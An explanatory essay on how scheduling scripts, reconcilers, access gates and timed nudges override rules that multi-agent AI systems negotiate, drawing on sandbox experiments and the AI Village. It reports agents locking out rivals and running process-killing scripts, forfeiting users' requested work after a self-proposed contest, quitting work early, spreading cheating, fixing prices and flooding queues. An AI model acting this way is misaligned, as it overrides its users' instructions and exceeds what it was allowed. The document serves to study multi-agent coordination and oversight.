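# When automated infrastructure overrides the rules AI agents agree among themselves

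## How scripted automation comes to override an agreement

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a message board. Companies and researchers increasingly run many agents in one environment, such as a server, a code repository, or a simulated town. The New York company Emergence AI set up such a town in May 2026, and according to the magazine Shaastra, its ten agents could hold town hall meetings and form governments. Agents that share an environment need the same machines and edit the same files, so they often agree on rules about who goes first, which files nobody touches, and when work stops. A rule that agents agree on in this way and expect each other to keep is called a negotiated norm.

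The agents share these environments with scripted automation, simpler software that follows fixed instructions and cannot read or discuss an agreement. Examples include the program that allocates computing time and the watchdog script that restarts anything that has stopped. Such a program sometimes overrides a negotiated norm, meaning that it undoes or blocks what the norm requires, even if nobody intended it to.

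*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment with all of these parts. Five coding agents had separate programming tasks but shared a single machine for running commands. Each agent had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation, within 25 minutes in the basic set-up. The agents could not decompile the file, so they could learn what the program did only by running it, and an agent without a time slot could issue no commands except a request for one. The agents negotiated for slots. Each one named the place in the queue it wanted, the time it needed and a bid out of its 1,000 credits, gave its reasons, and could message another agent privately. Every agent then voted on the order and length of the slots, and a scheduler (a program that decides when jobs run or who gets a shared resource) granted them on that basis.

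The researchers had told the agents to treat bids as the main criterion, but agents running on recent frontier models added further rules to the auction. One proposed breaking ties by task number, lowest first, and another later cited this as the board's established rule. Some pairs agreed to alternate for the rest of a task, and some agents gave up a better slot to keep an earlier deal. These arrangements depended on memory across rounds. Agents running GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27% of negotiation rounds and traded favours in 18% when they had this memory, and did neither without it.

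Before the run began, Kumar and colleagues set a maximum slot length to stop one agent from monopolising the machine. The scheduler also had a default allocation for when agents avoided negotiating. If all five agents had agreed to give one of them a slot above the maximum for a heavy build, the scheduler would not have granted it. This example is hypothetical, since the experiment was not designed to test such clashes. Kumar and colleagues mostly observed the reverse, with the agents' private arrangements changing what the operator's auction did.

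### Kinds of scripted automation

A scheduler overrides a norm through what it allocates. Other automation intervenes at other points, and where it intervenes affects whether an agent can notice the override.

A reconciler repeatedly compares a system with a stored description and corrects any differences in the system. One example is Argo CD, a tool for running applications on clusters of servers. Its *Automated Sync Policy* explains that operators keep the desired settings in Git, a system that tracks versions of files, and that the tool can change the live cluster to match those settings when the two differ.

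Access gates inspect an action before it takes effect and either allow or block it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. A classifier is a trained model, not strictly a script, but it has the same effect on an agreement if the agents cannot contest its decisions. The agents claimed their tasks in a shared database. If they had also recorded an agreement there to follow a procedure that needed a forbidden command, the classifier would have blocked the command without changing the recorded agreement.

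Timed prompts act on the agents themselves. During the same run, the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained, each encouraging it to keep going. A team that had agreed to stop early would still receive such reminders. A subtler case comes from the AI Village, a long-running project in which more than 15 agents pursue goals together in group chats. After every 40 actions, the software prompts an agent to write down what it wants to remember, and the agent then starts a fresh session with only its notes and recent events. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that an agent will sometimes forget it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. An agent could forget an agreed norm in the same way, though the prompt would be only part of the cause because the agent chooses what to write down.

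Enforcement bots penalise conduct after the fact. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) first tested a mechanism that removed any agent as soon as it was reported for a violation. In simulated marketing and chatbot competitions, agents that the researchers had fine-tuned on unrelated bad data filed false reports against their rivals, and the mechanism removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as rule-breakers. Such a bot responds to the report alone, so if two agents had agreed to settle their complaints privately, a third agent's report would still remove one of them.

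A legacy bot is an older automated account or script that still runs under rules that predate the agents. Any of the programs above can become one when the people who configured it leave for other work. Agents can also leave similar programs behind for each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents with conflicting instructions on one server wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes. Many of the agents that later agreed to a truce also cleaned up these scripts. This cleanup mattered because such a script keeps killing processes even after the agent that wrote it has agreed to stop.

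### From agreement to override

The agreement starts as text. Martin's agents kept claims and notes in a database, while those in *An Accidental Blackboard* recorded their progress in plan files in the repository, where other agents could read them. A norm may also exist only in an agent's memory. Traditional software agents ran on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, as Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) recount in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. Agents built on language models instead coordinate in natural language, which is flexible but ambiguous. Another agent can understand "Leave the timeout alone until the tests finish", but a script does not process it as an instruction.

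Scripted automation takes its instructions from sources such as a configuration file, a table of permissions or a clock. Argo CD, for example, uses the files in Git. It does not read the message board where the agents made their agreement, so the agreement cannot change what the tool does.

Scripted automation overrides an agreement through either timing or permissions. A reconciler needs no special power over the agents as long as it runs again after they act, because the last write to a setting takes effect. Gates and schedulers rely on permissions. An agent in SCARCE could run nothing outside its slot, and in Martin's set-up every request to the shared repository or database passed through a gateway outside the agents' sandboxes. Barring a security flaw, an agent cannot get past such a control by trying repeatedly.

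So the automation's version stands, and the agents may misread what happened, because a log may show only that a value changed back. In the server experiment, Anthropic found that all the models quickly assumed that others were impeding their work on purpose. In that case, the others were agents with rival instructions. An agent that made the same assumption when a reconciler reversed its change might blame a peer that had fully kept the agreement. This is an inference, since the experiment was a contest between agents.

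The conflict disappears if the agreement takes a form that the software acts on. An engineering post from Anthropic describes agents that claim a task by writing a text file into a shared folder. When two agents claim the same task, Git's synchronisation enforces the agreement by forcing the second to pick another.

Many agreements also fail without automation overriding them. The software company Cursor let agents coordinate through a shared file with locks, and the agents held locks too long, forgot to release them, or edited the file without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Sometimes the agents never really agreed. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had honest agents schedule a group meeting. In one configuration with seven teaching assistants, the agents failed every time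 when the organiser's agent handled each conversation separately, and succeeded in 90% of runs when all its conversations shared a context. In some of the failed groups, different assistants held different times for the same meeting. An investigator would have to rule out both neglect and this kind of misunderstanding before attributing a broken norm to an override.

### A two-hour agreement and a three-minute reconciler

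Suppose agents on a server agree to hold a setting at a new value for two hours. A reconciler whose stored description still contains the old value runs every 3 minutes, or 40 times during the agreement. If the agents change the setting only once, the first run restores the old value within 3 minutes, which ends the agreement in practice and leaves the other 39 runs with nothing to correct.

If one agent now reapplies the agreed value every 10 minutes without knowing when the reconciler runs, each reapplication falls at a random point in the 3-minute cycle. The value then lasts between 0 and 3 minutes until the next run, with an average of 1.5. It therefore holds for 1.5 minutes in every 10, or about 15% of the time, for a total of 18 of the 120 minutes.

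More generally, if the reconciler runs every *R* minutes and the agent reapplies the agreed value every *A* minutes, the value holds for a share *R*/(2*A*) of the time when *A* is at least as long as *R*. When *A* is shorter, each reconciler run removes the value for *A*/2 minutes on average, so the share is 1 − *A*/(2*R*). With *R* at 3 minutes, reapplying every 3 minutes gives 50%, and every minute about 83%. To reach 95%, the agent would have to act as a second reconciler working against the first, rewriting the setting every 18 seconds for two hours.

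The 3-minute interval is realistic. By default, Argo CD compares Git with the live system every 120 seconds plus a random delay of up to 60, and an older version of its documentation gives a flat 180. But the example also assumes that the tool reverts live changes, which Argo CD does only if an operator turns on an option called self-healing, and the agents may not have checked that setting. With the option off, the agents' value could last until something else, such as a new commit to Git, triggered a sync. With it on, the tool tries again after 5 seconds by default. If each restoration followed that quickly, an agent reapplying the value every 10 minutes would keep it in force less than 1% of the time.

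### Rules that block and rules that penalise

Researchers on multi-agent systems had terms for these differences well before language-model agents appeared. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) distinguishes regimentation, which builds a rule into the environment so that agents cannot break it, from enforcement, which leaves the rule breakable and penalises agents that break it. Regimentation guarantees compliance but greatly reduces agents' autonomy, according to *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017). It also allows no exceptions, and *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes how enforcement can come from a central institution, from other agents, or from the agent itself.

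The slot ceiling in SCARCE is regimentation. A reconciler falls somewhere in between, since an agent can depart from the stored value, but only until the next run. In the AI Village, agents must use a tool to request approval before they contact people outside. An agent could disobey a refusal, even though the tool looks like a gate, because the agents have their own email accounts and the software only instructs them not to go ahead.

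The environment seldom makes it impossible for agents to break the norms they negotiate. The agents in SCARCE kept their deals to protect their reputations and secure future favours, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether agents would go on to punish defectors. A norm that agents are able to break cannot override a rule built into the environment unless somebody changes the rule.

### Who may edit, who may decide, who answers

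In the server example, the simplest repair is to change the stored description. If an agent commits the agreed value to Git, the reconciler will maintain that value for as long as the entry stands. Whether the agent should do this depends on three questions of authority that people easily confuse.

Amendment power is the recognised right to change scripted automation together with the technical permission to do so. Account permissions determine who can edit the automation, so anyone who can write to the repository can change what Argo CD restores. They do not determine who has the right to decide. In Anthropic's server experiment, an agent with root access (full administrative control of the machine) noted that it could revoke its rivals' access but doubted that it had the right, calling the idea "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues".

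Agents do not reliably keep the two apart. In several of Anthropic's runs, the rivals settled their conflict peacefully with a performance contest, but the losers gave up their users' instructions, which were not theirs to bargain with. Chugh and colleagues found that agents accepted another agent's unverified claim that a commitment had been cancelled as sufficient authority to change it, sometimes after recognising that nobody had verified the claim.

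If a setting reverts and a long job fails, those responsible might include the engineer who wrote the stored description, the operator who switched on self-healing, and the users whose agents made a deal without checking what else was running. The eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* include repeated instances of agents misrepresenting human intent, authority and ownership, which would make responsibility harder to trace. Permission, the right to make a change, and responsibility for the result can also belong to different parties. An agent may have permission to edit a file that only a team leader has the right to change, while the company answers to the customers.

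There are four main views on whether the automation or the agents' agreement should take priority. One is that the automation should stay as it is and agents should make only agreements that fit within it. Another is that agents should be able to change the automation when their agreement calls for it. A third, more cautious view is that they should do so only after a person approves the change. Finally, designers could build the automation to take account of agreements, for instance by recording who owns each setting or by honouring a lease, a claim on a resource that expires unless its holder renews it.

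Little research addresses the dispute directly. Kumar and colleagues knew of no earlier study in which coding agents with separate goals negotiate repeatedly over a scarce resource and carry what they learn into later rounds. They have not yet compared the agents' arrangements with a central scheduler. Work on simulated societies does little to fill the gap, because most of it assumes fairly static environments and rarely models renegotiation or the breakdown of institutions, as Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*. Ye and Steinhardt studied norms that the designers had adapted from published policies and given to the agents in their prompts. Most of the evidence about overrides therefore comes from experiments on related questions, and applying it requires some inference.

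## What has happened in sandboxes and deployments

The closest thing to a direct test of this conflict is the server experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026.

### One backend, three languages

Anthropic modelled the experiment on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment. Its researchers started three copies of one Claude model on separate virtual machines and told one to migrate a Python backend to Rust, another to migrate it to Go and the third to migrate it to TypeScript. The backend, the server side of an application, ran on a fourth machine that all three could reach. The agents started with no information about one another. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model.

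When an agent deployed its own version, it replaced another agent's. The agents mistook this for deliberate obstruction and retaliated by disabling one another's accounts and running looping scripts that killed rival processes.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled. With Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the experiment, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens left unresolved. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

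The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because it reflects only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then reversed its actions before the agents reached a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

The truces often began when agents realised that their rivals had conflicting instructions and no hostile intent. They apologised in text files or in the notes attached to their code changes, explained the conflict, removed their scripts and asked for a person to intervene. If the Go agent had promised to leave the Rust backend alone but forgotten to stop its loop, the Rust agent would have seen what looked like a broken promise. Anthropic does not report that this happened in any run.

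The cleanup was fairly easy because the agents had written the scripts themselves within the previous few hours, and most could still log in to the machine. An agent locked out by a rival could not have removed its own script, so a truce after a lockout would have depended on that rival to restore access or remove the script. If the scripts had been months old and the agents that wrote them were gone, a truce between the current agents would not have been enough.

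In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a contest. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent, which expected to win, proposed that all three agree on a measurable performance test and let the winner take over the codebase. In its reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to avoid the appearance of "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result, and gave up the migrations their users had asked for.

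The contest ended the conflict without a lockout, which is more than most runs with the older models achieved. But *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), a study of two incidents involving groups of OpenAI agents, argues that how well a group coordinates and whether it stays within its authorised bounds are separate matters. The contest illustrates the difference. The three instructions were incompatible, so at least two users would be disappointed whatever happened, but the agents decided which two by using a test that one of the competitors had proposed. The agents that asked for a person to intervene left that decision to people.

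### Thirty requests a second

Agents can write automation that obstructs everyone even without rival instructions. In another experiment from the same post, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they quickly wrote background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. A single program polling at that rate would take 22 hours to send that many requests, so they probably came from many programs running at once.

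Anthropic attributes failures of this kind to how alike the agents are. When it asked 30 agents running the same model to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their code branches. A fast polling program makes sense for any one agent, but near-identical agents will all write one at about the same time.

The agents in the queue experiment had made no agreement, so their programs had nothing to override. The experiment still shows how fragile a later agreement would be. Suppose five agents share a queue that gives each free place to whoever asks next, and they agree to poll only once a second. Four slow their programs down, but the fifth forgets to. When a place opens, the fifth agent's next request arrives after a sixtieth of a second on average. Each of the other four has roughly a one in sixty chance of asking before then, so one of them gets the place about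 one time in fifteen. The fifth agent gets more than nine places in ten, though its fair share would be two in ten.

Anthropic suggests, as one remedy, a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and the model's propensity to collaborate. In the five-agent example, a forum would have produced the agreement but still left the queue to one agent. Somebody would also have to check that each program had changed.

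### A nudge to keep working

In the AI Village, the disputed resource is time. The Village's operator, the research initiative AI Digest, sets the working hours and usually a goal for the week. According to the AI Digest timeline, the agents ran for two hours a day at first and four by October 2025. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the day has since grown to eight hours, with 27 agents.

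Kozobarich noticed that once one agent announced that it was wrapping up for the day, others began wrapping up too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose sessions were short and technically broken, repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. The Village eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents, and Sonnet 4.5 needed repeated nudges before it went back to work. Some agents were still stopping early in the summer of 2026. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* mentions agents that refused further tasks because "time is up".

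In Sonnet 4.5's case, the nudge was a repair rather than a fault, because the operators had set the hours, the work was unfinished, and the agent had been promising to do it. The nudge also did not clearly override a negotiated norm. The agents copied one another in stopping, but Kozobarich does not describe them agreeing to stop or expecting each other to. A nudge is also much milder than a scheduler that refuses to run a command, because the agent can ignore it.

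The answer could change if the agents had finished. An idle timer does not measure whether the work is done, and some silences are useful. In January 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro posted "I am waiting" messages about every 45 seconds, recognised the habit as a flaw, and tried to break it with the pause function. During an earlier week in which the agents gave each other "therapy", the same agent stayed productively silent for more than 175 minutes, which AI Digest counts as a breakthrough in its timeline. An idle timer would have prompted it to act in both cases.

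Agents in the Village also do too much. When asked to think of uses for a tool that let them call on humans, they expanded a scavenger hunt within five minutes into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Kozobarich argues that agents lack stable signals of when they have reached a goal, so they may stop too soon or keep producing. A nudge to continue corrects early stopping but may encourage overproduction. It would probably create a lot of unnecessary work for a team that had finished and agreed to stop.

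### Other clashes in the Village

The Village's public timeline contains further cases, though it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's 120 runs per model. Claude models write many of its summaries, and AI Digest warns that these may contain inaccuracies. The cases can show that a kind of clash occurs, but not how often. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, calls the Village's events existence proofs and advises caution in generalising from them.

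One clash involved an outdated reminder. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* describes the agents electing DeepSeek-V3.2 on a Monday in January 2026, after a three-way tie and a runoff. The next day the system banner still contained the instruction to elect a leader. Binksmith explains that the operators put a reminder of the current goal in each agent's system prompt, the standing text it receives, so an instruction can remain there after the agents have carried it out. GPT-5.1 ruled that the leader's term was weekly, which fitted the operators' phrase "this week's goal", and the group avoided a second election that day. On the Friday the agents voted again anyway, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won 9–0.

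In the same week, two fixed limits blocked plans the agents had already agreed on. They unanimously approved a version of their interactive fiction game, but the repository where they meant to publish it was write-protected, so they used a public Google Drive link instead. Later they decided to send an archive through the group chat in twelve pieces. The chat's length limit cut off the first piece, and the archive was still on one agent's machine when the day ended. Both limits were visible as soon as the agents ran into them.

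Agents can also obey a restriction that does not exist. For most of the Village's first year, its agents believed that only administrators could switch on GitHub Pages, a service for publishing websites from a code repository. AI Digest recounts that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 discovered that whoever created a repository could do it. By then the mistaken rule had spread through 18 files of the agents' own handbook. No software enforced the rule, but the agents had taught it to one another and planned around it. Any agent that had created a repository could have disproved it by trying to switch on Pages there.

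Agents can wrongly blame either a peer or the infrastructure for a failure. During a game in March 2026 in which agents could vote out suspected saboteurs, the agent Claude Code had a technical failure and the others voted it out. An administrator explained the next day that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". This supports the concern that agents will blame a peer for an infrastructure failure. In September 2025, however, the agents had spent much of a debating week documenting supposed platform bugs, 48% of which could not be reproduced. An agent's report that "the system undid our agreement" therefore needs checking against the logs before anyone acts on it.

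Most of the Village's trouble comes from the agents themselves rather than from automated infrastructure. Agents have damaged shared repositories or interfered with each other's code in every goal so far, according to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*. When an agreed change disappears there, it makes sense to suspect another agent first.

### Rules that rest on goodwill

Some norms do hold without software to enforce them. On one day in February 2026, a dozen Village agents added 211 entries to a single file, increasing the total from 276 to 487. To avoid collisions, each agent publicly claimed a range of entry numbers, fetched the latest version of the file before uploading changes, and told the others when it had finished. The arrangement mostly worked, and when it failed, the agents reported and fixed the problem within minutes. Conditions were favourable because the agents shared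 a goal and the whole group could soon see any mistake.

Larger groups with more at stake have found this harder. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO to manage what they shared, but a HOLD worked only on agents that chose to follow it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) quotes an agent that followed a HOLD while believing that many others were violating it. Import AI (2026) reports a similar problem at Google DeepMind, which set 100 agents to work on mathematical problems. Some learned to cheat, and the cheating spread suddenly through the group. Other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools to stop it.

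An automated check that rejected dishonest solutions would have helped the agents who opposed cheating in DeepMind's swarm, because it could have enforced a rule that many of them evidently wanted. An environment without any scripted automation would avoid overrides, but every norm would then depend on the agents least inclined to follow it.

### Who looks after the automation

The cases differ most in who could fix the automation when it got in the way. The Village's operators control its banner, nudge and working hours, and Kumar and colleagues controlled the scheduler they configured for their coding agents. An operator may have good reason to override an agreement among agents, for example when the agents agree to fix prices, as they did in another of Anthropic's experiments. When the override is a mistake, the agents can at least ask somebody about it. Village agents can write to a help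 address, although a reply may take a while. In February 2026 two of them wrote to it about a website that would not load even after an administrator reported switching it on, and the site was still down when the day's session ended. After announcing a goal, the operators typically send only one to four steering messages a week, because they want to see how the agents manage alone.

When agents made the automation, they could usually change it. The best example is the saboteur game of March 2026, described in AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026). Each day the agents rolled dice in private to decide who would secretly try to add egg references to a game the whole group was building. The others wrote a scanner that searched proposed changes for more than 45 banned words, and required two reviewers for every change. The scanner caught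 an "omelet" almost at once, but a phoenix, a mythical creature that lays eggs, got through. The agents then added phoenixes, griffins and dozens of similar creatures to the list, and the next day they caught all six of one saboteur's references before any entered the game.

The agents also had to keep the scanner from blocking legitimate work. The game already contained phoenix items, and the operators had told the agents to leave earlier saboteurs' additions in place, so a flat ban on the word "phoenix" would have conflicted with a standing rule. Instead, the agents allowed a baseline number of uses. Over nine days and more than 300 proposed changes, only two egg references got past the defences. The second was a drawn shape, which a word search could not detect. The scanner was scripted automation that served the group's purpose, and the agents who made it were still there to amend it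 when it fell short.

The killing scripts and the polling programs also belonged to agents, but each agent maintained its own. A group can revise a shared scanner with one change, whereas a truce holds only if every agent running a script stops it and the others trust or verify that it has.

Agents sometimes have to deal with automation that has no operator watching it and no author who can step in. In November 2025 the Village's agents were supposed to be writing blogs, but several stopped to help the agent o3 fix a broken GitHub workflow, a set of jobs that GitHub runs automatically. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) reports more than 17 failed runs in a row. For part of that time o3 was editing a copy of the file in a duplicate folder, so those corrections never reached the repository. Missing credentials then blocked the agents for more than 66 hours, and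 they began writing about the problem instead. Claude Opus 4.5 later described the episode as being "lured off-mission". The workflow's failures diverted the agents from their goal, but it did not break any rule they had agreed on. o3 left the Village at about the time the project ended. If a workflow like this one starts working again after its maintainer has gone, later agents inherit it as a legacy bot.

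None of these accounts describes an old script that runs as its author intended and reverses an explicit agreement between agents, which would be the purest form of the problem. Instead, the unattended automation mostly failed to run. Another Village check kept failing in February 2026 because of a stale cache, until Claude Haiku 4.5 found the cause. *Agents of Chaos* reports similar failures outside the Village. Its agents could use heartbeats, which wake an agent at fixed intervals, and cron jobs, which run at set times. Scheduled tasks frequently failed to fire, and some agents had no working cron jobs for the first few days. A task that fails to run can also break an agreement. If two agents agree that a scheduled task will release a lock at noon and the task never runs, the waiting agent sees only that its partner still holds the lock.

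## The view that the automation should hold firm

The simplest response to these clashes is to leave the automation as it is and expect agents to make only agreements that fit within it. Supporters of this view argue that a rule is more useful to everyone who relies on it if the agents cannot renegotiate it. This can be true even if a scheduler makes no better decisions than the agents would.

### Who benefits from a fixed rule

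One benefit is predictability. If each of the five agents in SCARCE gets one slot per round, the agent in last place can plan its tests around a wait of at most four maximum-length slots. If the others can agree to lift the maximum, that agent's wait depends on a negotiation that may not have happened yet.

A fixed rule can also protect newcomers, who have no past favours to trade and may not know what the others have settled. One SCARCE agent proposed breaking ties in favour of the lowest task number. Under that rule, a sixth agent that joined later with the highest number would lose every tie without having voted on the rule. A scheduler that broke ties at random would give it the same chance as the others. Even long-standing agents in the AI Village are partly newcomers, because they start each session with little more than their own notes.

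The people with the most at stake may not be part of the agents' conversation. The agents that lost the performance contest on Anthropic's server gave up work their users had asked for, and agents that fix prices do so at the expense of customers. An operator can protect these people with a rule that the agents cannot vote away.

Some writers argued for fixed rules without software in mind. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government should bind itself to rules announced in advance, so that people can foresee how it will use its power and plan their own affairs. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a policymaker who makes the best decision at each moment can still end up with a worse result overall. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people expect the government to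 put up flood defences once houses are there, they build the houses. The same could happen with a slot limit. If agents expect it to be relaxed during heavy builds, they have a reason to start them.

### Governors and laws

Researchers on multi-agent systems built this view into software more than twenty years ago. Marc Esteva and colleagues in Barcelona developed electronic institutions, environments in which agents written by different people could trade without having to trust one another. An early model was the fish auction in the Catalan town of Blanes.

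*On the Formal Specification of Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2001) specifies an institution in four parts. The first is a shared framework that sets out the roles agents can take and the language they use. The second is a set of scenes, which are conversations that follow a fixed protocol, such as a single auction. The third is a structure that connects the scenes and determines which roles can move between them. The fourth is a set of normative rules that state what an agent must do because of its earlier actions. The institution prevents agents from making any move that the protocol does not allow.

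Agents in an electronic institution do not talk to each other directly. Each one has a governor, a program that belongs to the institution and passes messages in both directions. Suppose an auctioneer is calling out falling prices for a crate of hake, and a buyer's agent sends a bid at €90. The message then goes through these steps:

1. The governor checks that the message is well formed and uses the institution's vocabulary.
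2. It checks that the agent has the role of buyer in this scene, since a buyer may bid but may not open a sale.
3. It checks that the auction is at a stage where the protocol allows bids.
4. It checks any further conditions the designers have set, for example that the buyer has enough credit.
5. If the message passes, the institution moves the auction to its next stage, and the other participants' governors tell their agents about the bid.

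Now suppose the buyer has only €80 of credit, but another buyer has promised to lend it €10. The governor finds €80 in the account and rejects the bid. This overrides the two buyers' agreement, but it protects the seller, who had no part in the loan and would bear the loss if the lender backed out. The buyers could still go ahead if the institution let them transfer credit before the bid.

A governor has less control over agreements to do nothing. If all the buyers agreed to stay silent until the price fell to €50, the governor would have no message to reject. The designers could set a minimum price, but they would have to anticipate the problem.

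Naftaly Minsky and Victoria Ungureanu developed a less centralised version, described in *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000). Each agent communicates through its own controller, and every controller in the group applies the same explicit law. When an agent sends a message, its controller consults the law and a small record of details about that agent, such as its remaining credit. The law determines whether the controller forwards, changes or blocks the message, and how it updates the record. The recipient's controller applies the law again when the message arrives.

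The buyer's controller would check the €90 bid against the €80 in its record and stop the message before it left. It would not need information about the whole auction, because the law refers only to local events and records. This lets the system grow without a central checkpoint. The law also does not depend on how an agent works internally, which suits agents built on language models, whose knowledge Bădică and colleagues describe as a black box.

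Both systems depended on messages that a program could check. Most agents now write to each other in ordinary prose, and an older governor could not tell whether "happy to cover the difference" was a loan. Designers have therefore placed fixed checks on actions that agents must still take in a structured form, such as submitting a file or placing an order.

### Fixed checks around 1,000 agents

Anthropic's run of 1,000 agents in November 2026 combined considerable freedom with checks of this kind. Martin describes how the agents received 60 statements to prove: Fermat's Last Theorem and 59 intermediate milestones. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. The researchers specified only this hierarchy, and the agents worked out the rest of their organisation through their shared database.

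The checks around the agents did not depend on what they agreed. Each agent worked on its own branch of the code and submitted proofs to a shared main branch, where a grader checked them. If ten agents had agreed to treat a difficult step as proved, their agreement would not have made the grader accept it. None of the tools Martin lists let an agent edit the gateway that carried its requests. The timed reminders to the lead also arrived whatever the agents had decided, but they did not force the lead to do anything.

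Anthropic coordinated its agents more tightly in its first formalisation, published in September. Early attempts failed when agents lost track of the project, and the researchers solved this with Prove2Me, a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones. The November team worked without it, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. It also had a newer model and 47 proved lemmas from the first project, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the looser organisation. Still, the run shows that agents can divide the work among themselves while the checks on their output stay fixed. Because the agents all had the same goal, it does not show how they would have reacted to a check that blocked something they wanted.

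### An order that waits for unread messages

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested a fixed check on agents that each served a different user. In all four environments, teams of such agents did worse than a single agent serving everyone. One environment involved group food orders, restaurant reservations and trip bookings for 4, 8 or 16 people, one of whom had a particular request.

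In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for a shared dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has told his agent in a note that the team should not spend the budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain gluten-free sides will do. An order that follows the note costs $91.90. Only the agent that opened the cart can check out, and ordering closes after about 21 minutes.

The agents could send each other private messages, but each message arrived only after the recipient had finished its current turn. An agent could therefore place the order while Darius's request was still waiting to be delivered. Across the 25 scenarios and four models, the agent that placed the order or booking had been sent the request in 94–99% of cases, but had it in view at that moment in only 47–67%. Groups kept the request 56–68% of the time when that agent had it in view and 19–36% when it did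 not.

The researchers added a gate to the server that provided the ordering tools. If an agent has unread messages when it tries to check out, the server rejects the order and tells the agent to read them and confirm again. Because the gate only counts unread messages, it avoids the problem an old-style governor has with interpreting prose. The agent still makes the decision, and it can read Darius's request and ignore it.

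To test the gate, Paliskara and colleagues took group orders and bookings that had failed and ran them again, with these results:

| Change in the rerun | Claude Opus 5: request kept | Claude Sonnet 5: request kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated lead can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The message gate, notes on items, and sign-off from each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

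Many failed orders succeed on a second attempt anyway, so the first row is the baseline. The gate improved on it by about 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Restricting checkout to a lead made almost no difference, which suggests that a fixed rule helps only if it addresses the cause of the failure.

These percentages exclude reruns that never placed an order and some that were invalid for other reasons. Excluding them could make the gate look more effective than it was, since a group that kept receiving messages might miss the deadline. The researchers started with 142 failed runs for Opus 5 and 186 for Sonnet 5. Even if every excluded rerun counts as a failure, the gate rescued at least 61% of the Opus 5 runs and 54% of the Sonnet 5 runs, while a plain rerun rescued at most 43% and 29%.

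The researchers also added house rules to the agents' instructions, telling them to consult everybody before ordering and not to remove another person's items without a message from that person's agent. In new runs, the share of requests kept rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. But agents still often ignored the rules. More than 90% of the harmful edits to another person's items came before any message from that person's agent. This is a good reason to build such a rule into the software.

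Written rules worked much better in the study's simulated clinic, where agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients. Instructions that included a ban on passing those patients off to alternatives raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than those of a single agent without the extra instructions. An operator should therefore find out whether agents will follow a written rule before making it impossible to break.

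### Rules that go stale or get exploited

Critics of fixed rules can point to the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied explicit rules developers had gathered from human experts. Bădică and colleagues note that developers could trace such a system's reasoning step by step, but that it failed when a question fell outside its rules. Extending the rules by hand was slow, which limited the approach. Scripted automation has the same weakness. In the AI Village, for example, an outdated banner displayed an instruction to elect a leader after the agents had already elected one.

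Agents can also exploit a fixed rule. An agent trying to stop a group order could keep sending messages to whoever held the checkout button, and the message gate would refuse the order each time. That attack is hypothetical, but the false reports that Ye and Steinhardt observed worked in a similar way.

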